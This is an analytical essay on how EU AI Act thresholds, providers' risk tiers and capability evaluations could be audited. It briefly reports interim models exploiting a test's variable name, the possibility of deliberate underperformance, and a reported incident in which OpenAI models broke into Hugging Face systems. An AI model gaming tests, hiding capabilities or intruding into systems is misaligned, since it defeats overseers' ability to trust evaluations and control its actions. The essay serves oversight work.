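Epoch AI rated its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models. For many of the others, it had to infer the computation from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known totals. For some, it relied on little more than the model's quality and the developer's resources. Someone with the provider's records can therefore determine whether a model is over the compute threshold, but everyone else often has to guess. The Commission can demand those records, and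 an auditor would need them too.

The chairs of the Code's safety and security chapter said they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers and that the compute threshold might soon be a poor fit. Twelve developers is within that range, but the number of models is likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its projection for 2027 ranges from about 10 models if investment disappoints to about 80 if it booms. In each scenario, regulators have to raise their threshold or deal with many more models.

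This matters because the legal definition follows the most advanced models, while the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, one of the leading models of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold was then quite close to the frontier. As more models pass it while falling well short of the frontier, more providers will have good grounds to contest the presumption. For each challenge, the Commission has to decide what the most advanced models can do and whether the contested model matches them. Raising the threshold would mean fewer challenges, but it would also leave more small, efficient models below it.

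### Measuring high-impact capabilities

When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, it had not yet specified how to measure high-impact capabilities. It did write that the standard for them rises as the best models improve.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, offer a way to turn this moving standard into a number. Their study is another of the six that the Joint Research Centre released, and it does not represent the Commission's position. The method has five steps:

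1. Choose a varied set of benchmarks. The worked example uses four: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and HumanEval (short programming tasks).
2. Run many models on all of them. The example has 33 models, ranging from weak to strong.
3. Put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average score and dividing by a measure of how widely its scores spread.
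4. Apply principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this sum as general capability.
5. Calculate the sum for any new model and compare it with that of a reference model, which serves as the cut-off.

In the example, a model's score is the weighted sum of its shares of correct answers on four benchmarks, minus 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for the MATH questions and 1.98 for HumanEval.

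OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% correctly. With these rounded weights its score is about 0.98, and with the exact ones 0.99. To avoid the expense of running all the tests on weaker models, the study suggests stopping early. A model that scores below, say, 65% on MMLU-Pro would not count as having high-impact capabilities.

The formula determines which models are covered only once someone picks the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the enforcement authority, because it involves legal and policy considerations as well as risk. They use GPT-4o as an arbitrary example, and add that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. In their table, nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o. If the reference were o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two would score high enough.

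Comparing these scores with Epoch AI's figures shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. The models below all date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have long since surpassed them.

| Model | Training FLOP according to Epoch AI | Score according to Hobbhahn and colleagues | Over 10^25? | At least level with GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | probably under 10^25 | 3.11 | Probably not | Yes |
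| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.11 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.99 | Yes | Reference |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | 0.49 | Yes | No |

The highest-scoring of the 33 models, o3-mini, was probably below the compute threshold. It is a small reasoning model, and training compute is likely to understate the ability of such models. Llama 3.1 405B used about as much training compute as GPT-4o but scored much lower.

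These scores need some caution. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, appears to beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the hardest maths problems by 73% to 57%, which is hard to believe. The study estimated a few missing scores statistically, which might explain this result.

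Even with clean data, some models would fall close to the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and missed the GPT-4o cut-off by 0.05. Three more correct answers on GPQA-diamond's 198 questions would have roughly closed the gap. In the study's robustness tests, dropping any one benchmark reversed the order of only about 4% of model pairs, so the ranking as a whole seems stable. But the choice of benchmarks could well decide whether a model just under the cut-off reaches it.

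The weighted sum also captures only 69% of the variation in the scores. It measures general ability, so it could miss a model that is mediocre overall but very good at biology.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the cut-off and the test instructions every six months, partly because leading models soon get nearly everything right on an old benchmark. They thought this might already have happened with HumanEval. They also expect that some providers might deliberately score badly, so they suggest banning training on the test questions and letting the authority's result prevail if the authority gets a better score with the same method.

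If the Commission adopted such a scheme and published the details, two competent auditors would usually reach the same verdict on a model between updates. The scheme would then be close to a definite criterion, and a better one than computation for small, capable models. The study leaves open whether the method would suit legal classification.

### Breadth and reach

Whether a model is general-purpose is a separate question. The European Commission looks for training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, but it allows exceptions both ways. For instance, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

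*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing models directly in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. It sets no pass mark, and it shows that the result also depends on how the scores are averaged. A model that scores 0.9 in three areas and 0.1 in the fourth has an ordinary average of 0.7. Its harmonic mean, which gives much more weight to low scores, is 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.5, the model would be general-purpose by the ordinary average but not by the harmonic mean. The choice of average matters little for the largest chatbots, since they do well in all four areas.

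Another of the six studies, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, is about reach, the number of people who interact directly with a model. According to CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, they argue that even a model that is not advanced can do harm, for example by reinforcing stereotypes or spreading misinformation, if millions of people use it every day. Under their proposal, providers would report user numbers every month, and the AI Office would decide when a model's reach was large enough. The study sets out several possible thresholds.

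User numbers have worked fairly well as a criterion under the DSA, and most AI companies already track them. Article 51 of the AI Act allows designation for an equivalent "impact", and Annex XIII lists reach among the criteria. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which suggests that popularity alone is not enough. The provider of a popular but unremarkable model could use that definition to challenge its designation in court.

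### Models that stay inside the company

Companies use some of the most capable models only in-house and never sell them. These models may be far above the compute threshold, so the dispute is about whether the duties apply to them.

The argument against covering unreleased models is that the Act's duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, which normally means supplying it to others. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and the Act has a general exemption for research, testing and development before release.

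The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model used to decide which customers lose their accounts would seem to qualify, but one used only to help researchers try out new training methods probably would not.

The difficult case is a model that writes much of the code for the provider's commercial products or helps build its next model. Such a model looks essential because the provider could hardly run its business the same way without it. But helping to build models is also development in the ordinary sense, and if every such model counted as placed on the market, the exemption would cover very little.

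In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because they have kept it in-house. Andrš discusses a July 2026 security incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report found that a research model used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role".

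The Commission's broad view of what counts as one model could decide some of these cases. An in-house model that comes from the same pre-training run as a released one is arguably the same model, so the duties that apply to the released version extend to it. This argument doesn't cover a model that the provider trained separately and never released.

Providers may need an answer soon. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

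### What the figure tells an auditor

Premise 1 holds well enough for a large commercial model on the EU market. The provider can tell from its records whether training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and if it did, the duties apply unless the Commission agrees to an exception. Coverage remains uncertain for models near the threshold, for small models that match the most capable ones, and above all for models that companies do not release.

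Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means. This seems too pessimistic about coverage. Providers estimate their own computation, but the law sets the compute threshold, and the Commission can demand the records and decides on exceptions. The criticism fits the risk tiers better, since providers write those themselves.

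The fact that a provider owes the duties is very little evidence of how well it has met them. Two companies could each train a model with the same 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but one might spend months testing whether its model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, while the other might spend a weekend.

If a provider has tied its lighter tests to amounts of computation, as the Code allows, an auditor could also compare the training logs with the dates of the tests to check whether the provider ran them on time. But the auditor needs a capability threshold to judge whether the results should have stopped the provider from going ahead.

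## How capability thresholds are defined, and by whom

Once a model falls under the duties, its provider must compare the model's capabilities with thresholds the provider wrote itself. The second premise of the argument for definite criteria is that a test result can fall clearly on one side of such a threshold. The Code limits what a provider may write, and some of those limits are easy to check, but the provider chooses the wording and any numbers in it.

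### What the Code requires of a risk tier

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, the tiers for the four specified risks must describe what a model can do. The provider may also take into account the model's propensities (what it tends to do), estimates of risk and "other suitable metrics". For example, a provider could base a tier on a model's ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a bank's payment system, but not on its having ten million users alone.

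The extra factors can make a tier harder to apply. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. An auditor would have to find out how Anthropic's staff use a model, because testing the model alone would not show whether it meets this threshold. Anthropic could also bring the same model back below the threshold by removing that access.

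The tiers must also be measurable, a word that the Code's glossary does not define. On a narrow reading, a tier is measurable if a repeatable test gives a result that the provider can compare with a cut-off. On a broad reading, it is measurable if experts can judge from the evidence which tier a model is in. The broad reading has some support in the Code, because tiers may incorporate risk estimates and Measure 3.4 allows purely qualitative estimates, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". But experts can rate almost anything, so the requirement adds little unless it is read narrowly. The Code is more exact about other terms. For example, it defines attackers who do not work for a state as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

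The Code requires at least one tier beyond what the model has reached. Otherwise the model could become much more dangerous without entering a new tier. An auditor can check this condition by reading the developer's Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the Framework it wrote for the Code, has three tiers for cyber offence. The top tier is worded almost identically to the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's older, voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concludes that the company's Astra model meets the Critical threshold, so Astra appears to be in the top tier. Unless the full Framework already contains a higher tier, OpenAI needs to add one to comply with the Code.

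The same summary sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but the Code lets providers replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four it specifies, and harmful manipulation is one of the four. Here too, the full Framework could contain the missing tiers, and an auditor with access to it could quickly check.

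Finally, the provider must describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify why this method ensures that the risks are acceptable. An auditor can check that a justification exists, but judging it is harder because the provider has to connect a test result with harm in the world. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tier begins where a model raises beginners' success at one laboratory step by 10 percentage points. If 20 people a year attempted an attack, two more of them would get past that step. If one in fifty of those completed all the remaining steps, the model would add 0.04 attacks a year, or one every 25 years. A real provider would have little evidence for most of these figures. Even with perfect figures, someone would have to decide whether one attack in 25 years is acceptable, because the Code does not set a limit. The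 Code also allows the provider to express the whole estimate as "low".

### The words that companies have chosen

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts capability thresholds among the elements these policies share.

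OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary framework and another written to meet legal requirements. An auditor needs to know which one a threshold comes from, because a company could breach its voluntary framework and still follow its legal one. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU, and keeps its voluntary Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is also voluntary. When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, it said the document covers California's law and "other regulatory requirements".

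The table compares one biological threshold from each company.

| Part of the threshold | Anthropic, known weapons | OpenAI, CBRN Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novice actors", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| How much help | Enough to "significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
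| Compared with what | No baseline | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| To do what | Make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and deploy them | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| How much harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | No minimum in the tier itself |

Both thresholds depend on how much the model helps, but neither gives a number. One uses the word "significantly" and the other "meaningful". OpenAI's is clearer about the baseline for comparison. A fixed baseline matters because each new model may add only a little to what people could already do with the previous one. If each model were compared only with those from the year before, none might count as providing meaningful help, even if five years of models together had made a weapon much easier to build.

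Anthropic's second biological threshold, for novel weapons, is more specific. It covers a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, the experts number in the hundreds, and the harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These details rule out many disagreements, but two auditors could still disagree about whether a model substitutes for an expert or only assists the team.

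The two companies also seem to set their thresholds at different levels of harm. OpenAI's summary counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm. Anthropic generally uses "catastrophic" for the most extreme outcomes, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A model that helped science graduates make a poison capable of killing 200 people could therefore reach OpenAI's tier but stay below Anthropic's threshold. Each criterion could still be definite despite this difference in policy, but an auditor could not tell the public that the two companies' models had passed the same test.

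Some of the examples OpenAI gives for its tiers overlap. A Tier 1 model may give step-by-step instructions with specific parameters and troubleshoot common failures without prompting. A Tier 2 model gives detailed information that enables "accurate and successful troubleshooting". If a model talks a student through a failed experiment, an auditor could reasonably put it in either tier.

#### Cyber offence

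Anthropic sets no threshold for cyber offence in its voluntary policy, but covers it in its compliance framework. OpenAI's Tier 2 describes a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing obstacles to larger attacks, including by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets from start to finish. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's voluntary policy, called the corresponding threshold there vague, noting that a model might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates anything. Because Tier 2 introduces automation with the word "including", one auditor might read it as an example and decide that the tier covers such a model, while another might decide that automation defines the tier.

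A model reaches Tier 3 if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. "Without human intervention" is quite easy to check, because the test logs show whether a person stepped in. It is harder to check whether a model has met the "many" requirement. If it broke into 3 of 20 systems that the testers considered hardened, even complete logs would not show whether three counts as many.

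The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers state the assumptions behind their threat models, including what tools, skills and resources an attacker needs, and whether the attacker is a novice or a sophisticated group. If OpenAI specified that a "small organization" has, say, five people and €100,000, testers could at least design a trial around those figures.

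#### Numbers behind the words

OpenAI also uses numbers, though its summary does not include them. Before release, it runs tests as proxies for the tiers, with performance levels set in advance. Suppose it decided that a model might have reached a cyber tier if it solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks. An auditor could check that OpenAI chose 60% beforehand and that the model scored 45%.

This still would not settle which tier the model was in. OpenAI says some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. The final decision, in either direction, reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An auditor can therefore verify the score but has to reconstruct the judgement. Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty more directly, saying in its policy that it cannot currently specify in great detail, in advance,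 which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

### One trial, three verdicts

A hypothetical trial shows how much can depend on a threshold's wording. A provider recruits 80 people with basic scientific training to attempt a difficult laboratory task that stands in for part of making a weapon. Half of them can use the model. Of the 40 without it, 4 succeed (10%). Of the 40 with it, 10 succeed (25%), a gain of 15 percentage points.

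With so few people, some of that gain could be luck. The usual measure of the uncertainty is the standard error of the difference:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 40 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 40) ≈ 0.083

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 16 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31 points. Roughly speaking, the data are compatible with a model that gives no help and with one that quadruples the success rate.

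Three auditors can apply the provider's threshold, "significantly helps novices", to the same evidence and reach different conclusions without any of them making a mistake. One concludes that the model has reached the threshold because the success rate was two and a half times as high. Another concludes that it has not, because the result is not statistically significant (the interval includes zero). The third concludes that the trial was too small to tell.

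More precise wording would remove the disagreement, but different rules give different verdicts:

| Rule | Verdict on the trial |
|---|---|
| The model reaches the tier if the measured gain is at least 10 points | Reached |
| The model reaches the tier only if the whole 95% interval lies above zero | Not reached |
| The model reaches the tier unless the whole 95% interval lies below 10 points | Reached |

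The rules also give the provider different incentives. Under the second, a small trial helps the provider. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 7 to 23 points and the model would reach the tier. A provider could avoid this by recruiting fewer people.

Under the third rule, a small trial works against the provider. Even if the model gave no help and 4 of 40 people succeeded in each group, the interval would extend to about 13 percentage points, so the model would count as having reached the tier. With equal results in both groups, the provider would still need around 70 people in each to show that the model was below the tier, and more to be fairly confident of showing it. This seems the better rule for a dangerous capability because it gives the provider a reason to gather more evidence. OpenAI has similarly treated models as having crossed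 a threshold when it could not rule this out.

A definite version of the threshold might therefore read: "A model is in this tier unless a trial with at least 150 biology students in each group puts the upper end of the 95% interval for the gain below 10 points." The Framework would also have to specify the task, how to score it, how long participants have, and what the group without the model may use. An auditor could apply this wording without deciding what "significantly" means. The provider would still have chosen the 10-point figure, and whether that figure is right would remain open.

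### The Code's own comparison test

The Code contains one test that looks much more like a benchmark, which is whether a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. If it is, the provider does not have to use outside evaluators before release, give independent researchers free access to the model afterwards, update the Model Report every six months, or publish a summary of the report.

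The reference model, which serves as the standard of safety, must normally have gone through the Code's full process, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. But any model that was on the market before the safety and security chapter appeared in July 2025 can be used without having gone through that process, as long as the provider knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

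The new model must meet three conditions to qualify. The provider must not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The model must score no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". And the provider must know of no difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially.

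The condition on benchmark scores is the most definite, since an auditor can run both models on the same questions, but whether a model meets it depends heavily on the margin of error. If two equally capable models were compared on ten benchmarks, chance alone would put the new model ahead on each one about half the time. If the results were independent, the probability that it would be ahead on none of them would be (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. Without some margin, almost no model would qualify, even one exactly as capable as the reference model.

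The Code does not specify how large a negligible margin is. If both models can answer about 60% of questions like those on a 400-question benchmark, their scores can easily differ by up to 7 points by chance. Suppose the new model scores 64% and the reference model 60%. An auditor who takes "negligible" to mean one point would fail the new model, but one who takes it to mean the statistical margin of error would pass it.

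The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk, which makes the test easier to pass, but it must also add "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors, which makes it harder. Small increases could also add up, because a model that passes and completes the rest of the process can serve as the reference for the next one. If each of five successive models were 4 points better than the last, the fifth would be 20 points better than the original reference. The ban on ignoring other reasonable grounds for concern should prevent this, but an auditor would have to compare several past models to notice it.

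These problems are fairly easy to fix. The AI Office could publish a list of benchmarks with a margin for each, and require a comparison with the original reference model as well as the most recent one. Two auditors would then usually agree on the scores. But if a new model passed, they would know only that it is no more capable than the old one on those benchmarks, so they could call it acceptable only if the old one was.

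### Thresholds that changed as models improved

A threshold is fixed in advance only if the provider does not rewrite it when a model comes close to it. Companies have often rewritten theirs, and Anthropic's changelog records its revisions back to 2023.

Anthropic's original policy had a threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help. Reaching it would have triggered higher safety standards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint", which leads only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, saying it no longer thought these capabilities, at the level it had first considered, required the stronger protections. In the same update it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety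 level by the time it built models at the current one. The Code now restores part of that promise for signatories by requiring them to define a tier their models have not reached, but it does not require them to define the tests for that tier.

After a complete rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic reworded the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May "to better track the threat model of concern". It revised the threshold for automated research in April and July.

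Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes numbers, but even these may not make it definite. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution and in a way that seems likely to lead to more acceleration. In Anthropic's example, "effective scaleup", a measure that combines more computation with better algorithms, normally increases ninefold in a year. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

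Suppose that without AI's help, progress would have slowed from a ninefold to a threefold increase a year, but AI kept it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what would have happened otherwise, since two years of threefold increases make a ninefold increase, but the rate is the same as before. In July Anthropic decided that a model in this case would not have reached the threshold, because a steady rate gives no strong reason to expect acceleration. That is a sensible answer, but until then a careful auditor could have decided either way. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

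None of this proves that Anthropic moved its thresholds because its models were about to cross them. Its explanations are plausible, and some changes added detail or new thresholds. An outsider can read the stated reason for a change but cannot easily tell whether it was the real one. An auditor would need the test results Anthropic had when it made each change to check this.

A developer can weaken the consequences of crossing a threshold without moving the threshold itself. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing models with "high" risk if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". It would even consider releasing a "critical" risk model if a competitor had already released something similar.

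The case of Astra is more favourable to OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and two weeks later OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. It had applied the threshold's existing, vague wording to its own disadvantage. But the same wording would probably have allowed it to decide that the systems Astra could break into were not "many" or not "critical", and an auditor would have struggled to prove otherwise.

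### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how far such frameworks bind the companies that write them. It scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, covering how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. It supports each of the 780 scores with quotations from the framework and reasoning, and suggests improvements.

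The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. In risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, such a company would have scored 39%, the lowest of the four areas. Companies could therefore improve their thresholds by copying each other, but by less than they could improve their governance.

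Under the criteria, a company should first state its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It should then pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable safeguard standard that it must meet once that sign appears. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them, either in numbers or in words. This suggests that the wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological thresholds is fairly typical. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

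The scores are less precise than they look. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgement, that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that companies may do more or less than they have written down. Their standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, through a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to propose. A score of 18% is low by that standard, but it doesn't mean that a company does 18% of what the Code requires. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. An auditor would probably find the study's quotations more useful than its percentages, because the auditor can check whether a phrase such as "may consider" commits a company to anything.

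### Why write a tier in advance?

Even a vague tier gives an auditor a written record of where the provider drew the line, which the online platforms' duty of "proportionate" mitigation did not. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. The Code requires a changelog for every update to the Framework, with a version number, the date, and an explanation of how and why the provider changed it. An auditor can compare these dates with those of the test results. If a provider raised a tier from 35% to 50% three days after a model scored 41%, the auditor could ask for an explanation without knowing anything about virology.

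The Code's two-week interval between approving a Framework and releasing a model does not apply to later updates, which only have to reach the AI Office within five business days of approval. A provider could arguably change a tier on the day it releases a model and report the change the following week. It would still have to justify the new tier, but a rule that new tiers apply only to models not yet tested would be much easier to audit.

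Capability thresholds also measure danger more directly than the compute threshold, which can miss small but capable models. An auditor would rather have a somewhat unclear answer about whether a model can hack than an exact figure for its training compute, provided someone can make the answer clearer over time.

Anthropic has a serious argument against making thresholds too exact. When it gave up tests specified in advance, it explained that such tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger requires, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Benchmarks do go out of date quickly, which supports this argument. But a provider can keep the general description of a tier stable and attach a dated list of tests, cut-offs and rules for uncertain results, which it replaces as better tests appear. For each model, an auditor would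 use the list in force when testing began. OpenAI already partly does this by setting performance levels in advance. Companies could also share wording, since METR (2025) has published an example of a Framework, drawing mainly on the Code, that they are free to copy.

Premise 2 can therefore be met, but OpenAI's published tiers and the thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy mostly do not meet it. An auditor can check definitively whether a provider has tiers for all four risks, whether any tier lies above the current model's capabilities, and when the wording changed. But if a model is near a threshold, the auditor usually cannot tell from the published wording alone which side it is on. The wording is sufficient for models far from a threshold, such as one that is very poor at biology or one that designs a new pathogen unaided.

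Providers may have little reason to write more exact tiers voluntarily. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that commits to "35% on this test" is much easier to catch in a violation than one that promises to act on "meaningful" assistance. The EU's fines are for breaching the Act, but a provider faces a similar choice when it writes its tiers. If regulators accept "meaningful" as measurable, a company that chooses a number takes on a legal risk that competitors with vaguer tiers avoid.

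## Elicitation: whether a result below the threshold can be trusted

Suppose a provider accepts the legal risk of defining a tier exactly and writes that a model reaches it by completing 20% of a set of hacking tasks. Its model completes 12%. An auditor can confirm from the logs that the score is correct, but the model might have done better in a different test. The third premise of the argument for definite criteria is that the auditor can trust a score like this one.

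### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

A model that breaks into a test system is clearly able to, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Elicitation is the work of bringing out everything a model can do, and a test that brings out less under-elicits the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, calls its capability results a "lower bound". Better prompts, further training, longer runs or different software around the model could all bring out more capability. Yet OpenAI relied on low scores when it concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology, a level that covers helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra scored below the cut-off on all four tests related to that threshold.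 On one of them, a protein-design test, it scored 0.528 against a preliminary cut-off of 0.600, close enough that a better set-up might have taken it past the cut-off.

Some successes are misleading as well. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target without being told how many there were. Some interim versions of the model worked out that there was exactly one from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI noticed this by reading the transcripts. Transcripts of failed attempts can also reveal a broken tool or a refusal, but they can't show what the model would have done with a better set-up.

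How much a failure proves also depends on how easy the task was. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, give the example of HonestCyberEval, a cybersecurity test that shows the model which section of code contains the flaw. A model that cannot exploit a flaw with this much help is unlikely to find and exploit one by itself. Passing is only a weak sign of danger, because real attackers get no such hints. But if the model failed because the test software crashed, the result is not evidence of inability, however easy the task was.

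### What testers can change

The same model can get very different scores depending on:

- the prompt, which may tell the model to plan its work or break the task into steps;
- the tools it can use, such as a command line, a programming environment or the internet;
- the scaffold, which is the software that runs the model in a loop, passes it the results of its actions and sometimes has several copies check each other's work;
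- the number of attempts, and whether anyone picks out the best one;
- the computing time for each attempt, usually counted in tokens;
- fine-tuning, a round of further training on the kind of task in the test;
- refusals, which testers can largely avoid by using a version of the model without the training that makes it decline dangerous requests.

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers many of these techniques and describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". The institute, a British government body that tests AI models, writes that such techniques can improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times the compute. At that rate, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the AI Act's compute threshold, could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

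### How a set-up or a run of bad luck can hide an ability

Suppose the model that completed 12% of the hacking tasks completed 6 out of 50, with a command line, one attempt at each task and a limit of 200,000 tokens. Another team then gives the same model a debugger, ten times as many tokens and a scaffold that keeps notes, and it completes 13 tasks, or 26%. Both teams counted correctly, but the tier begins at 20%, so the model is below it in the first set-up and above it in the second. If the Framework specifies only the tasks and the 20% threshold, the provider can use the simpler set-up and still comply, and an auditor who sees only those logs will not know that the model could reach 26%.

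A second attempt at each task might be enough to reach the threshold. If the model had an independent 12% chance on every task, it would solve about 23% of them in two attempts (1 − 0.88²). But if it always solved the same six tasks and never the others, extra attempts would change nothing. The auditor can tell which case is closer to the truth only if the provider ran each task several times.

Chance also limits what a run of failures can prove. Suppose a model makes 60 independent attempts at one difficult attack and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. This falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so that is the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would expect about five successes. Testers would need 299 failures in a row to bring the upper limit below 1%, and about 3,000 to bring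 it below 0.1%.

The calculation accounts only for chance. If all 60 attempts used the same faulty tool, another 3,000 with that tool would be no more informative.

### What the Code asks of testers

Appendix 3 of the Code sets the standard for the tests in a provider's full risk assessment. The lighter tests at trigger points during training do not have to meet it, so a low score on one of them is weaker evidence.

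Appendix 3.1 requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. As Samwald and colleagues define these terms, a test has internal validity if its result is as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from methodological flaws that could undermine it. It has external validity if the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside that setting. It is reproducible if other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

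Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. At a minimum, testers must match what the misuse actors in the provider's risk scenario could get out of the model, and test it in the way it is expected to be used. If a company plans to build the model into a coding assistant with internet access, for example, testing it as a plain chatbot is not enough.

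Appendix 3.4 covers the people and resources behind the tests. It applies to the provider's own teams, and outside evaluators must get comparable support.

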